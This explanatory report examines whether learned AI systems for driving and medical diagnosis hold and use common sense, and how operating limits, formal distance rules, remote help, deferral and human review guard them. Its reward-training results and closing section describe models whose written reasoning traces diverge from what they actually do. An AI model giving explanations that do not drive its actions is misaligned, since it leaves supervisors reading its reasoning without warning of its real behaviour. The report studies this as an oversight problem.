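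Learning common sense from broad data works only if a model both contains the relevant knowledge and uses it when choosing a path or a treatment. There is much stronger evidence that large models contain this knowledge than that they reliably use it.

### From camera images to a path

The best-documented driving models of this kind are NVIDIA's openly released Alpamayo family. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes a vision-language-action model that takes in two seconds of video from two front cameras and a record of the car's movement. The model first turns each image into tokens, the units a language model processes. It divides an image of 448 by 280 pixels into a grid of 32 by 20 squares, then halves the grid's resolution in each direction, which leaves 160 tokens. The tokens for images and for pieces of words are both lists of numbers, so one network can process them together.

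The model uses these tokens to generate a reasoning trace, typically a sentence or two long. One published example includes a mention of traffic cones and a statement that the car is moving to the right to avoid construction barriers.

A smaller network, the action expert, then produces the path. It outputs 64 pairs of numbers, one pair for each tenth of a second, giving the car's acceleration and how sharply it turns. Simple geometry converts these into positions. For example, at 10 metres per second, a curve with a radius of 50 metres turns the car by about one degree in a tenth of a second.

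The action expert finds these numbers by flow matching, which starts with random values and moves them towards a plausible set in a few steps:

$$a_{t+\delta} = a_t + \delta\, v(a_t, \text{observations}, \text{reasoning})$$

Here $a_t$ is the current draft of the controls, $\delta$ is the step size and $v$ is the direction of change the network has learned. During training, engineers mix a human driver's controls with random noise and teach the network to predict the driver's controls minus the noise. If the noise for one number is −2 and the driver's value is 1, the correct direction is 3, and ten steps of size 0.1 move the number from −2 to 1. Starting from different noise can lead to different paths, such as waiting behind an obstacle or going round it.

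According to *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026), the action expert can use the larger network's internal results for both the images and the trace. The path can therefore depend directly on the images. In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) found that changing the meaning of a trace altered the path far less than blanking the cameras did.

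### Learning by imitation

NVIDIA built Alpamayo-R1 on Cosmos-Reason, a vision-language model trained on 3.7 million questions and answers about images and video to give it physical common sense. NVIDIA then trained the model to imitate human drivers, using recordings from a collection of 80,000 hours of driving in 25 countries. This resembles training a classifier, except that the correct answer is whatever the human driver did next.

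Recordings show what a driver did but not why, so NVIDIA added reasoning traces to 700,000 video segments. Annotators first identified possible causes from the two seconds before a labelled moment, which for a sudden event came about half a second before the driver reacted. They then watched the next six seconds to see what the driver decided. This order kept them from explaining a decision by something the driver could not yet have seen.

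People produced or checked roughly a tenth of the labels, and models such as GPT-5 wrote most of the rest. The driving model thus gets some of its everyday knowledge by learning to reproduce a general model's explanations of driving videos.

The method still relied on some hand-written knowledge, which it was intended to avoid. Each trace had to fit a list of 15 driving decisions, such as yielding or changing lanes, that the engineers had written by hand. The entry for stopping at fixed points mentions red lights and school buses.

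A model that has only copied good drivers is also poorly prepared for its own mistakes. If a small steering error takes the car off the line a human would have driven, the recordings contain fewer examples of how to recover, so the next error may be larger.

### Learning from rewards

In reinforcement learning, the model makes several attempts at the same scene and a scoring system rates them. Training makes attempts that score above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. If four attempts score 1, 2, 2 and 5, the average is 2.5, so only the last one becomes more likely.

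NVIDIA's score had separate parts for the trace and the path. Another model graded the trace from 0 to 5 against a reference explanation, and a simple program checked whether the trace and the path described the same manoeuvre. The score also penalised collisions, jerky movement and distance from the human driver's path. The researchers added these rewards in steps:

| Training | Average path error | Grade for the trace | Agreement of trace and path (0 to 1) | Close encounters |
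|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 2.12 m | 3.1 | 0.62 | 6.9% |
| With a reward for the trace | 2.19 m | 4.5 | 0.53 | 5.8% |
| With rewards for the trace and agreement | 1.92 m | 4.5 | 0.85 | 6.2% |
| With rewards for the trace, agreement and safety | 1.94 m | 4.4 | 0.83 | 3.7% |

Rewarding the trace alone produced much better explanations but slightly worse paths, and the explanations matched the paths less often. So a model can learn to explain a scene sensibly without driving accordingly. The improvement in the explanations may also be overstated, because the same kind of automated critic supplied both the reward and the final grades. The largest drop in close encounters came with an explicit penalty for unsafe paths.

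NVIDIA has since released AlpaGym, software for reinforcement learning inside a simulator. NVIDIA's *Taking Alpamayo to New Heights with Driving Foundation Models and Closed-Loop Training* explains that a recording continues the same way whatever the model does, whereas in the simulator each braking or steering decision changes what happens next. If the car cuts in too early, a simulated driver behind it can brake. The model then has to deal with the results of its own errors, which imitation learning seldom requires.

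### Alpamayo in rare situations

In tests on recorded drives, reasoning helped more in difficult scenes, as the position predicts. On a set of challenging cases, Alpamayo-R1 had a path error of 0.868 metres, compared with 0.994 metres for a version trained to output only a path. That is a 12.7 per cent reduction, compared with 4.8 per cent on less demanding cases. The measure is generous because the model proposes six paths and only the one closest to the human driver's counts, whereas a real car has to pick one.

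The simulator results are weaker. *Alpamayo-R1* reports that the car left the road 35 per cent less often and had 25 per cent fewer close encounters, but the test used only 75 scenarios. Departures from the road fell from about 13 scenarios to 8, and close encounters from three to about two, which is well within the margin of error. Other road users followed their recorded paths without reacting to the car. NVIDIA also excluded events in which the car strayed more than four metres from the recorded route, because the simulated images become unreliable beyond that distance.

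The next version, Alpamayo 1.5, came out in March 2026 (NVIDIA, *Alpamayo 1.5*, 2026), and the latest, Alpamayo 2 Super, followed in the summer. *Nvidia advances autonomous driving with Alpamayo 2 Super* (Awan, 2026) describes rare and complex events as the new model's main target. The model has 34 billion parameters, more than three times as many as the previous generation, and can use seven cameras. In NVIDIA's test on 1,434 challenging recordings, the extra size and training reduced the path error by only half a centimetre, from 0.916 metres for the smaller Alpamayo 1.5 Nano to 0.911 metres.

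In a larger simulator test, with 913 scenes, Alpamayo 2 Super scored 1.50 (±0.13) and the smaller model 1.37 (±0.10), so their error ranges overlap. In the Alpamayo-R1 tests, this score was the average number of kilometres between incidents such as leaving the road or coming too close to another road user. If NVIDIA still calculates it that way, the newest model has an incident about every 1.5 kilometres in these scenes. NVIDIA gives no score for human drivers in the same scenes, so it is hard to tell how close the model is to human performance.

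NVIDIA's results on a test of reasoning about unusual driving scenes support the broader position better than its driving scores do. GPT-5.5, a general-purpose model, scored 0.502, while Alpamayo 2 Super, which was built for driving, scored 0.433. The general-purpose model evidently contains a great deal of knowledge about roads, more than the driving model could express. But the test graded explanations and did not require GPT-5.5 to control a car.

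### Waymo's learned models

Waymo combines a fast network with a slower one. The fast network uses camera, lidar and radar data to identify objects and describe the scene. The slower one is a vision-language model trained using Google's Gemini and meant to recognise rare situations such as the burning vehicle. A third network, the decoder, uses both outputs to predict what other road users will do and to generate a path for the car.

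Waymo rejects designs in which a single network turns images directly into steering commands, because engineers cannot easily see why such a network went wrong. It uses learned knowledge to propose a path and relies partly on explicit constraints to reject a bad one. A separate safety system checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic laws.

Waymo trains its driving model with reinforcement learning in simulation. The model also learns from recordings of real journeys. Another model, called the Critic, searches these recordings for poor driving, and software generates better alternatives as training examples. Waymo then tests the revised model in simulation before putting it on the road.

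Waymo reports that its cars have less than a tenth as many crashes with serious injuries as human drivers. This is strong evidence that a largely learned system can drive well overall, but the figure is an average over ordinary journeys, so it is weak evidence of how the system handles rare situations such as burning cars or closed freeways. In describing its models, Waymo explains how the vision-language model should help in such situations but does not measure how often it does.

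In August 2026, Waymo cited police hand signals at a crash site as an example of why cars need vision-language models. Less than three months later, it filed the recall over officers who direct traffic by hand. Having a vision-language model on the car did not ensure that the car stayed stopped, though the model may not have misread a signal, since the officer was hidden from view.

### Generating situations that cars seldom meet

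A world model is a network that predicts how a scene will develop, usually in response to an action. Given a street scene and a decision to brake, it generates the next moment, then uses that moment to generate the one after. Engineers can train a driving model in these generated scenes, or a car can use them to compare plans before acting.

Waymo (2026) built its world model on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind system trained on a large and varied collection of videos. Most driving simulators are trained only on a company's own recordings, so they have little basis for simulating events the company's cars have never encountered. Waymo adapted Genie 3 to produce lidar data as well as camera images, and has used it to generate a tornado, an elephant in the road and a pedestrian dressed as a dinosaur. Engineers can create a scene by describing it or rearrange its traffic. They can also replay a real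 journey with a different decision, for example to see whether a car that gave way could safely have gone first.

Waymo's published examples from February 2026 include a residential street submerged in flood water. In April, one of its cars drove into a flooded road in San Antonio. Waymo has not said whether it had trained the cars on generated floods, or how the cars behaved in them. Training on realistic floods would not teach a car to avoid them unless the training also penalised driving into them.

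Generated scenes can help with detection. *M4World* (2026) describes a world model that learned from a few clips to generate a truck carrying a tree in varied surroundings. A detector trained with these scenes found more such trucks and did no worse on ordinary objects. But the method adds training examples of a rare case that someone has already noticed is a problem, so it doesn't address cases nobody has thought of.

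World models can also run inside the driving system. *DeepSight* (2026) predicts a simplified overhead view of the next several moments instead of complete images, which leaves out details that do not affect driving. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) warns that inaccurate predictions can be dangerous, because a generated future may look plausible but turn out wrong once the car acts. For example, if a world model's training data shows many cars splashing through puddles and none stalling in deep water, the model may predict that the car will get through a flooded road, and a planner that relies on this prediction will choose that road.

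### Turning a language model into a diagnostician

A general language model learns a good deal of medicine from its training text. *Aligning Clinical Needs and AI Capabilities* (Peng, Li et al., 2026) surveys several ways to add more. Developers can continue the original training on medical papers and records, so that the model predicts medical text better. They can also train it on questions with answers that experts have written or selected, which teaches it to respond as a clinician would. A third method is to have it work through a case in steps before giving a diagnosis.

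Developers can strengthen step-by-step reasoning with the same kind of reinforcement learning that NVIDIA used for driving. The model attempts a case with a known diagnosis several times, and training favours the attempts that reach that diagnosis. Experts don't have to write out the steps. But rewarding only the final diagnosis does not train the model to make a sensible plan for the patient, and poor plans were the most common failure of the model in the NHS study.

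Peng and colleagues compared 18 models on 5,000 questions. Models specialised for medicine tended to do better on diagnosis, while large general models often did better at supporting decisions and holding a conversation. Size alone did not explain the differences. These results suggest that medical training improves diagnosis more than the other two tasks, though the specialised and general models also differed in other ways.

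A model can also learn from expert discussions without retraining. Since 1923, the *New England Journal of Medicine* has published case conferences from Massachusetts General Hospital, in which an expert physician reasons through a difficult case before an audience. *Teaching large language models to reason like expert diagnosticians* (Buckley, Conci and colleagues, 2025) describes CaBot, a system that uses these conferences. For each new patient, CaBot finds two similar cases among more than 6,000 and gives them to an existing model, such as OpenAI's o3 or GPT-5.4, as examples of expert reasoning. The model then makes up to 25 searches of 1.6 million medical abstracts and writes a differential diagnosis, a reasoned list of the diseases that could explain the findings.

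CaBot scored 81 per cent on the text questions in a benchmark built from these conferences, while o3 alone scored 76 per cent. Part of that lead came from looking up papers. When asked to find the source of a medical claim, CaBot included the right paper among its ten suggestions 54 per cent of the time, compared with 27 per cent for o3. On questions with images, CaBot scored 68 per cent and o3 scored 67.

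### Ordering tests one at a time

A published case includes the relevant findings, but a doctor starts with a complaint and has to decide which questions to ask and which tests to order. Some systems imitate this process. The model receives a short description of the case, generates a question or orders a test, and uses the response to revise its list of possible diseases. It stops when another test seems unlikely to change the diagnosis enough to justify its cost.

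*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori et al., 2025) turned 304 of the journal's conference cases into exercises of this sort. One language model held the complete case and revealed findings only when asked. A Microsoft system in which o3 played a panel of doctors with different roles diagnosed 80 per cent of cases correctly. Experienced generalist physicians averaged 20 per cent and spent more on tests, but they had to work without colleagues, search engines or reference books, and the cases would normally go to specialists.

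Buckley and colleagues measured how much each stage of a case contributes to the diagnosis by giving o3 the findings from 377 cases in order. After the first finding, o3's list of possible diagnoses included the right one in 27 per cent of cases, and by the fifth its accuracy had risen by 28 percentage points. The model did not have to request these findings. Chiu and colleagues found that a model can do much worse when it has to, so Nori's result probably depends heavily on how the Microsoft system organised the questioning.

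### How the models compare with physicians

For each of 31 cases, five internal medicine physicians read one discussion by CaBot and one by the journal's own expert, without being told which was which. They identified the author correctly in 16 of 62 judgements, while guessing would have given about 31, so they usually mistook the machine's text for the expert's. On the 22 cases they scored for quality, they also rated CaBot higher for its list of diseases, its reasons, its citations and how well it held the reader's attention.

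These ratings show that CaBot writes a convincing expert discussion. They are weaker evidence that the patient would have been better off, because raters can give high marks to a fluent argument that leads to a poor decision. The journal's cases may also have been in the models' training data, though Buckley and colleagues found similar performance on newer cases that were unlikely to have been included.

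The same researchers tried CaBot on 72 patients referred to the Undiagnosed Diseases Network, a US research programme for people whose doctors could not explain their illness. Using only the referral letters, CaBot got the broad category of disease right for 50 patients (69 per cent) and ranked the correct diagnosis first for 35. But for 46 of the 72, the answer counted as correct was the network's own leading hypothesis from the records. The network had diagnosed the other 26 by evaluating them, and CaBot named the specific disease or gene for 13 of those.

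Some letters also seem to have mentioned the diagnosis. In a subset of 26 patients whose letters did not, CaBot got the broad category right for 10 and named the specific disease or gene for 8. That is far below the headline figure but impressive, given that other doctors had already failed to diagnose these patients. Buckley and colleagues give no score for physicians working from the same letters.

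The comparisons leave little doubt that current models have expert medical knowledge and can apply it to written cases, but they provide much weaker evidence about common sense. Someone had already picked out the important findings in each conference case, and nobody had to notice that two tablet strengths made up one dose or that a patient must be getting insulin from somewhere else.

### Unwritten facts, rare events and slow models

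A model trained on text may miss common knowledge if people seldom write it down. Supporters reply that images and video show much of what text leaves out. Few people write that a sofa on a car roof may fall off, but many videos show badly tied furniture. Developers can also ask for the missing facts, as NVIDIA did with millions of questions about the physical world. This works, but it requires some of the labour that learning was supposed to save, and it covers only the facts that somebody thinks to ask about. Medicine is harder because there is far less video of how nurses and patients actually use medicines.

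Dangerous events are also rare in driving recordings. *CLAP* (2026) accepts that vision-language models contain common-sense knowledge about traffic, but calls rare situations the well-known weak point of driving systems built on these models. Each kind of rare event can also occur with different road layouts, weather and traffic. Training a model repeatedly on unusual cases can make it forget what it learned about ordinary ones.

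Collecting more of the same recordings may not help much. When NVIDIA increased the training data for a small version of its model from 100,000 to 500,000 video segments, the path error fell from 1.016 metres to 0.880. Quadrupling the data to two million segments reduced it only to 0.874. The model was small and the amount of training was fixed, so a larger model might gain more. The test also covered general driving, so it does not measure rare events directly. Still, the result fits the supporters' view that the missing knowledge has to come from broader data or simulation.

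*CLAP* takes a more modest approach and corrects a model's failures on particular stretches of road, such as a complicated junction or a lane that is often blocked. That could prevent repeated mistakes at a known location, but it would not help a car at the same kind of junction in another city, as general common sense was meant to do.

Large models are also slow for a moving car. Alpamayo-R1 takes 99 milliseconds to process a scene on a powerful NVIDIA graphics card, and 70 of those are spent writing the trace. A car on a motorway at 30 metres per second travels three metres in that time, which is acceptable. If the model wrote its path as tokens instead of using flow matching, it would take 312 milliseconds, and the car would travel more than nine metres. Alpamayo 2 Super is much larger, and its parameters alone take up 68 gigabytes at two bytes each.

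The main reply is distillation, in which a large "teacher" model trains a smaller "student". The teacher processes many scenes without a time limit, and the student learns to reproduce its outputs. For a fallen tree, the teacher might assign probabilities of 70 per cent to changing lanes, 28 per cent to stopping and 2 per cent to driving on. The student learns more from these probabilities than from a single correct answer, because they also show that stopping is reasonable and driving on is not. NVIDIA presents Alpamayo 2 Super as a teacher for models small enough to run in a car, and Waymo distils its large models for the same purpose.

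*Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* agrees that a car may benefit from distilled reasoning without running a large language model while it drives, but adds that unusual road users or ambiguous human signals may still require reasoning on the spot. A distilled model learns from the scenes its developers chose. It may copy the language model's response to a hundred fallen trees and still fail to handle a collapsed scaffold, even if the language model could have handled it.

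## The case for limiting the system instead

A car that has learned about fallen trees may still fail at a collapsed scaffold. Supporters of the third position do not expect developers to close every gap of this kind, and think they can manage without doing so. Stankovic writes that the real problem is to avoid errors and nonsensical outputs, and that common sense is worth adding if it helps with that. He cites a study in which people agreed on whether an answer made sense about 80 per cent of the time for simple matters such as facts about technology, but only about half the time where social norms were involved. Crashes and harmful prescriptions are therefore clearer targets for engineers than common sense, because anyone can count them.

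A lift can carry people safely without any knowledge of them because it can only travel up and down a shaft and will not start with its doors open. Developers can similarly restrict a learned system to situations it handles well, forbid its most dangerous actions, and have a person deal with the rest. McCarthy relied on this last safeguard when he expected physicians to make up for what MYCIN lacked. Stankovic does not go as far as the firmest supporters of this position, since he still expects domain-specific common sense to help.

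### Restricting where and when a car drives

The simplest limit is a smaller operating domain. On the day one of its cars drove into flood water in San Antonio, Waymo barred its fleet from faster roads at times and places with a high risk of flooding. It used weather-related controls and changes to the cars' maps, according to NHTSA. The software did not have to get better at judging water, because the cars were supposed to stay away from it. Restrictions are also quick to impose, whereas Waymo's software repair for construction zones reached the first cars four weeks after the May incidents in the Bay Area.

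A month after the flood restrictions began, heavy rain fell on Atlanta. AJC (2026), an Atlanta newspaper, reported that one of its videographers spent two and a half hours on a 20-minute trip because her Waymo got stuck three times. Waymo told Quartz (2026) that an unoccupied car "encountered a flooded road and stopped". Footage showed a car standing in water almost up to its headlights, and Waymo suspended service in six cities, according to Semafor's *Waymo suspends services in six US cities after flooding* (2026).

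Waymo said that the roads flooded before the National Weather Service had issued any flash flood warning, watch or advisory. The Next Web pointed out that the company's weather monitoring relied partly on those alerts. The restrictions covered only higher-speed roads, so they may not have applied to every street that flooded.

Better forecasting did not fully solve the problem. Waymo tracked a storm and reduced its fleet before the storm hit San Francisco on 18 November 2026, then paused the service at around 11 a.m. The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* (2026) reports that one car still blocked a flooded junction and another broke down elsewhere in the city. A company that stops its cars whenever forecasters expect heavy rain will strand few of them, but it will often leave passengers without a service because of storms that cause no flooding.

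Limits based on location are easier to enforce, because a car can always detect whether it is on a freeway. As long as Waymo keeps its cars off freeways, they cannot enter closed freeway lanes, but Waymo also gives up freeway driving.

### A following distance with a proof

A company can also limit what a car does wherever it drives. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017), from the driver-assistance company Mobileye, proposes Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a mathematical version of five rules that the paper describes as common sense, such as not hitting anyone from behind and taking care where visibility is limited. The car's planner can be a learned network and can choose any action the rules allow.

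Suppose a car travelling at speed $v_r$ follows another travelling at $v_f$, and the front car brakes as hard as possible, at a rate $b_{\max}$. The rear car takes a time $\rho$ to react. In the worst case it spends that time accelerating at a rate $a$, so it travels $v_r\rho + \frac{1}{2}a\rho^2$ and reaches a speed of $v_r + a\rho$. It then brakes at a rate of at least $b_{\min}$.

A car that brakes at a steady rate $b$ from speed $v$ travels $v^2/2b$ before it stops. The gap therefore has to cover the rear car's whole stopping distance minus the front car's:

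$$d_{\min} = v_r\rho + \frac{1}{2}a\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + a\rho)^2}{2b_{\min}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_{\max}}$$

If the result is negative, the required gap is zero. Comparing the two stopping points is enough because the gap grows while the front car is faster and shrinks once that car is slower, so the gap is smallest either at the start or when both cars have stopped.

If two cars are travelling at 25 m/s (about 56 mph) and the front car brakes at the hardest assumed rate, 8 m/s², it stops in 39.1 metres. In the worst case, the rear car accelerates at 3 m/s² during its 0.5-second response time, covering 12.9 metres and reaching 26.5 m/s. It then brakes at the gentlest assumed rate, 4 m/s², and travels another 87.8 metres before stopping. The required gap is therefore about 62 metres, or two and a half seconds of driving at the initial speed.

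Whenever the gap falls below this minimum, the rear car has to brake, after its response time, at a rate of at least $b_{\min}$ until the gap is safe again. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proved that a car that always does this will never hit the car ahead if the front car does not reverse or brake harder than $b_{\max}$. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) formally verified the distance rules for cars driving in the same direction and towards each other.

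The method also avoids part of the explosion of cases that Stankovic describes. The car calculates a separate acceleration limit for each nearby vehicle and obeys the strictest. Twenty vehicles require twenty calculations, however many ways their movements can combine.

The proof depends on the numbers assumed in it. If the front car brakes at 10 m/s² instead of 8, it stops almost eight metres sooner, and a rear car that kept the minimum gap could hit it. Engineers could assume that any vehicle might stop instantly, but the required gap would be 101 metres, which Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues consider too defensive for normal traffic. If engineers assumed instead that both cars brake at 8 m/s², the gap would be 18 metres. The researchers want regulators to set these values.

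A driver behind a lorry with a badly tied sofa on top hangs back, because a sofa that hits the road will stop much faster than the lorry could. The distance rule gives a car no reason to do so. It rules out one kind of collision, but many senseless actions involve no collision. A car can pass a stopped school bus or enter a closed lane while keeping the required distance from everyone, so the rule would not have prevented most of Waymo's recent failures.

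### Asking a person for help

When a driverless car's software can't confidently choose what to do, it can request remote assistance. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) explains that its remote staff do not drive the cars or watch them continuously. They answer specific questions, and the car's software can accept or reject their advice. A signal typically takes about 150 milliseconds to travel one way between a car and an American centre, and 250 milliseconds for centres abroad. The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports that only a US team that handles crashes and other incidents can move a stopped car.

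Nobody outside the companies knows how often their cars request remote help. Senator Edward Markey asked seven of the companies, and all of them refused to answer, according to his office's report *Remote Back Seat Operators*. In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote agents on duty at any time for 3,000 cars. Human Progress, which publishes evidence of technological and social progress, argued from this ratio that the cars must handle the vast majority of situations by themselves.

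According to Waymo's figures, 70 agents are on duty around the clock, which provides 11,760 hours of work a week. The cars gave more than 400,000 rides a week, so agents had at most 106 seconds for each ride on average. That is too little time for them to be secretly driving the cars. But if a typical request for help took 20 seconds, the same staff could answer five requests on every ride, so the cars could still need help often.

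Advice can also be wrong. The NTSB found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus after relying on incorrect information from a remote agent, although the companies assured Markey that their cars would ignore dangerous suggestions. Markey's office asked whether the agent held an American driving licence, since half of Waymo's remote staff work abroad and need only a local licence. This matters because not every country requires drivers to stop for a school bus, so a sensible person in Manila may not know a rule that nearly every adult in Texas knows.

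### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco. It affected 130,000 customers at one point, and Waymo cars stopped in the middle of streets with their hazard lights flashing, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025).

Waymo had correctly designed its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where every driver halts and then takes a turn. But a car would sometimes ask a person to confirm that this was safe. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many requests arrived together that a backlog formed. Some cars waited for answers on already congested streets. Waymo eventually paused the service and told its cars to pull over and park.

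Such a backlog can grow quickly. Suppose 70 agents each need 30 seconds per request, so together they can answer 140 a minute. If requests arrive at 100 a minute, hardly any car waits. If they arrive at 160 a minute, the queue grows by 20 every minute. After ten minutes, 200 cars are waiting, and the next car to request help will wait almost a minute and a half. Requests even out on ordinary days because cars meet problems at different times, but a power cut gives hundreds of cars the same problem at once.

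Stanford CIS noted that some robotaxis were also blocking others, so staff might have had to free them in a particular order, which is difficult when each request is handled separately. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) added that the outage had disrupted mobile networks too, and warned that an earthquake, flood or fire could leave hundreds of robotaxis frozen.

Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that Waymo's San Francisco outage looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. Supporters of limits can accept that explanation, because a company can hire more agents or withdraw its cars sooner. Koopman went further in Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), arguing that regulators should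 now require proof that the cars would cope with an earthquake.

Waymo's main technical remedy was to give its cars information about regional power cuts so that they would cross dark junctions more decisively. A human driver can infer a power cut from unlit shops and street lamps. Waymo thus improved its fallback partly by giving the cars an everyday fact that reduced the need for it.

### Deferral in diagnosis

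A diagnostic system can pass uncertain cases to a doctor, which researchers call deferral. It needs some measure of its own uncertainty. One method is to give a language model the same case several times and see how often its answers agree:

$$c = \frac{\text{number of runs that give the most common answer}}{\text{total number of runs}}$$

If 13 of 15 runs give pneumonia, $c$ is 0.87. If eight do, it is 0.53. A hospital that set its threshold at 0.8 would accept the first answer and send the second case to a doctor. As with MoBayes, a higher threshold lets fewer mistakes through but gives doctors more cases to review.

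*Advances in LLM Reasoning Enable Flexibility in Clinical Problem-Solving* (Shidara, Prem and colleagues, 2026) tested this signal on 100 questions written to mislead anyone who relies on familiar patterns. In one, a patient who takes blood thinners has become less alert, which would normally suggest bleeding in the brain and call for a head scan. But the patient has anencephaly, a condition in which most of the brain never formed, so the question works like a default rule with an exception. The right answer is to gather more information, an option that about half of the questions offered.

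The researchers ran each model 15 times per question, changing the patient's age by a few days to produce variation. They found that agreement between runs was a useful guide to when a model should defer, even on these misleading questions. Newer models tended to estimate their own uncertainty more accurately. The best model, Claude 4.1 Opus, averaged 75 per cent, compared with 66 per cent for five physicians, but the difference was not statistically significant.

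On 20 of the questions, most of the physicians were wrong. Claude 4.1 Opus answered each of these 15 times. It was right at least 11 times on 11 questions, wrong at least 11 times on five, and mixed on the other four. Deferring to physicians when the runs disagreed would probably catch the four mixed cases, but it would not help much, because most of the physicians had also got those questions wrong. It would miss the five that Claude usually got wrong if the wrong runs mostly gave the same answer, because the model would then appear certain. Claude 4.1 Opus is now several generations old, so current models may make fewer of these mistakes, but agreement between runs would still not reveal the ones a model makes consistently.

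### Loosening the limits in stages

Utah is testing whether limits can be relaxed as evidence accumulates. In October 2026, Nolla Health announced that the state had authorised its AI to issue initial prescriptions for acne. The company chose acne because doctors understand it well and it carries little risk. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) reports that doctors oversee the service in three stages. Patients must be at least 18, fill in a questionnaire and scan their faces from five angles.

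ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) describes how doctors' supervision changes:

| Stage | Patients | What doctors check | Minimum length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 100 | Two doctors approve every prescription before the patient gets it | 4 weeks |
| 2 | Up to 500 | One doctor reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly | 8 weeks |
| 3 | Later patients | One doctor reviews a tenth of prescriptions each month, and every case with a side effect or an escalation | Not fixed |

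To reach the next stage, Nolla needs 95 per cent agreement with doctors, no serious adverse events and the state's written approval. The contract, the Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), runs for 12 months. It bars the company from using its terms of service to disclaim liability for harm, which gives the company its own reason to be careful.

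These conditions are much easier to check than whether the AI has common sense, but small numbers of patients can reveal only frequent problems. If one patient in 200 has a serious reaction, there is about a 60 per cent chance that none of the first 100 patients will have one. In the third stage, a doctor who reviews a tenth of the prescriptions would miss most isolated mistakes unless they caused a side effect that someone reported.

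In an earlier Utah pilot, a system from the company Doctronic renews existing prescriptions for 192 drugs. Doctors check its output for the first 250 patients before it takes effect and for the next 1,000 afterwards, according to Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. Under the Utah Department of Commerce's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, the system may not start a new treatment, change an existing one or handle addictive drugs.

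In the first five months, the system recommended renewal in 72 per cent of cases, and doctors agreed with 91 per cent of those recommendations, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. That would fall short of Nolla's 95 per cent target, even though renewing a prescription seems like the easier task. But the sample was small and the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, so the state has begun an independent review.

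### Recognising the edge of the limits

Software can check some limits without interpreting the situation, by comparing a car's position with a map, a patient's age with 18, or a drug with a list. Other limits require interpretation. Nolla's AI is allowed to treat only acne, but spots can also come from an infection or a medicine the patient has just started, and a person or a system has to recognise when they do. A rule that keeps cars out of closed lanes likewise helps only if the car recognises a closure. Stankovic lists systems that "know what they don't know" among the important problems his article does not cover.

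Supporters can reply that recognition does not have to be perfect if the system errs on the side of caution. An unnecessary referral takes a few minutes of a doctor's time, which is worth it to avoid a dangerous prescription. This reply is stronger for acne, where a patient can safely wait a day, than for traffic, where a car that stops to wait is still on the road. In San Francisco, the cars' caution at junctions they were equipped to cross added to the congestion.

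The fallback may itself require judgement. Several companies told Markey's office that their cars often pull over if they lose contact with remote staff. This assumes that a car can find a safe place to stop without help. The kerb outside a fire station, like a lane behind cones, may be empty because cars are meant to stay out of it, and a car that does not understand this may park there. The Atlanta car had also carried out a fallback when it stopped in a flooded road.

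A system can also fail after it recognises a problem. The car in San Antonio detected that the water might be too deep but drove on slowly. A developer therefore has to build a system that notices the problem, treats it as serious and has something safe to do next. Narrow limits make each of these easier, but only a limit that the software can check directly removes the need for judgement.

### Do the supervisors stay alert?

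The case for limiting the system also depends on people catching the mistakes that the limits don't prevent, which is harder when the system is reliable. Uber's safety driver in Tempe was supposed to take over if the software failed, but she was looking at her phone when it did. A doctor who reviews 40 prescriptions a day from a system that makes one mistake in 400 will see a mistake about once every ten working days, and each correct prescription in between gives her more reason to read the next one less carefully.

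Improving the software can therefore bring less benefit than expected. Suppose a system makes mistakes in 5 per cent of cases and doctors catch 80 per cent of them, so that 1 per cent of patients receive bad treatment. A better version makes mistakes in only 1 per cent of cases, but doctors now trust it and catch only 20 per cent of them, so 0.8 per cent of patients still receive bad treatment.

Evidence from real clinics suggests that supervision by clinicians is an unreliable safeguard. When the language model in the Kenyan clinics gave harmful advice, clinicians fully rejected it only about two times in five. This figure does not measure over-reliance alone, because some of those who followed the advice might have made the same choice without the model.

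Over-reliance may also distort the evidence used to relax supervision. Nolla's doctors review a prescription that the AI has already written. If they tend to accept plausible suggestions, they may reach 95 per cent agreement more easily than if they had each written a prescription first and then compared it with the AI's. Having two independent reviewers helps only partly, because both see the same suggestion.

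The best reply is that a clinician using the system can be safer than a clinician alone even if the clinician misses some of its mistakes, as the Nairobi comparison suggests. That is a good argument for giving advice to people who would otherwise work without it, but a weaker one for letting a system act by itself with occasional checks.

Organisations can also test their supervisors. Airports insert images of fake weapons into baggage scans to see whether screeners notice them, and a hospital could mix known errors into the prescriptions that its doctors review. The share of errors the doctors caught would show how much protection their review gives, and the exercise might keep them alert. Deferral is another remedy. It sends doctors fewer cases, a larger share of them difficult, which gives doctors more reason to pay attention to each one. But the cases that the system keeps then receive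 little or no human review, including those it consistently gets wrong.

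## Whether a model's stated reasoning determines what it does

People who supervise a learned system can often read its reasoning trace as well as its decision. A trace may seem to show common sense, such as "slow down because a child is chasing a ball", but it makes the car safer only if it affects what the car does. If the planned path doesn't depend on the trace, the model can write a sensible explanation and still fail to slow down, and the explanation will give a supervisor no warning.

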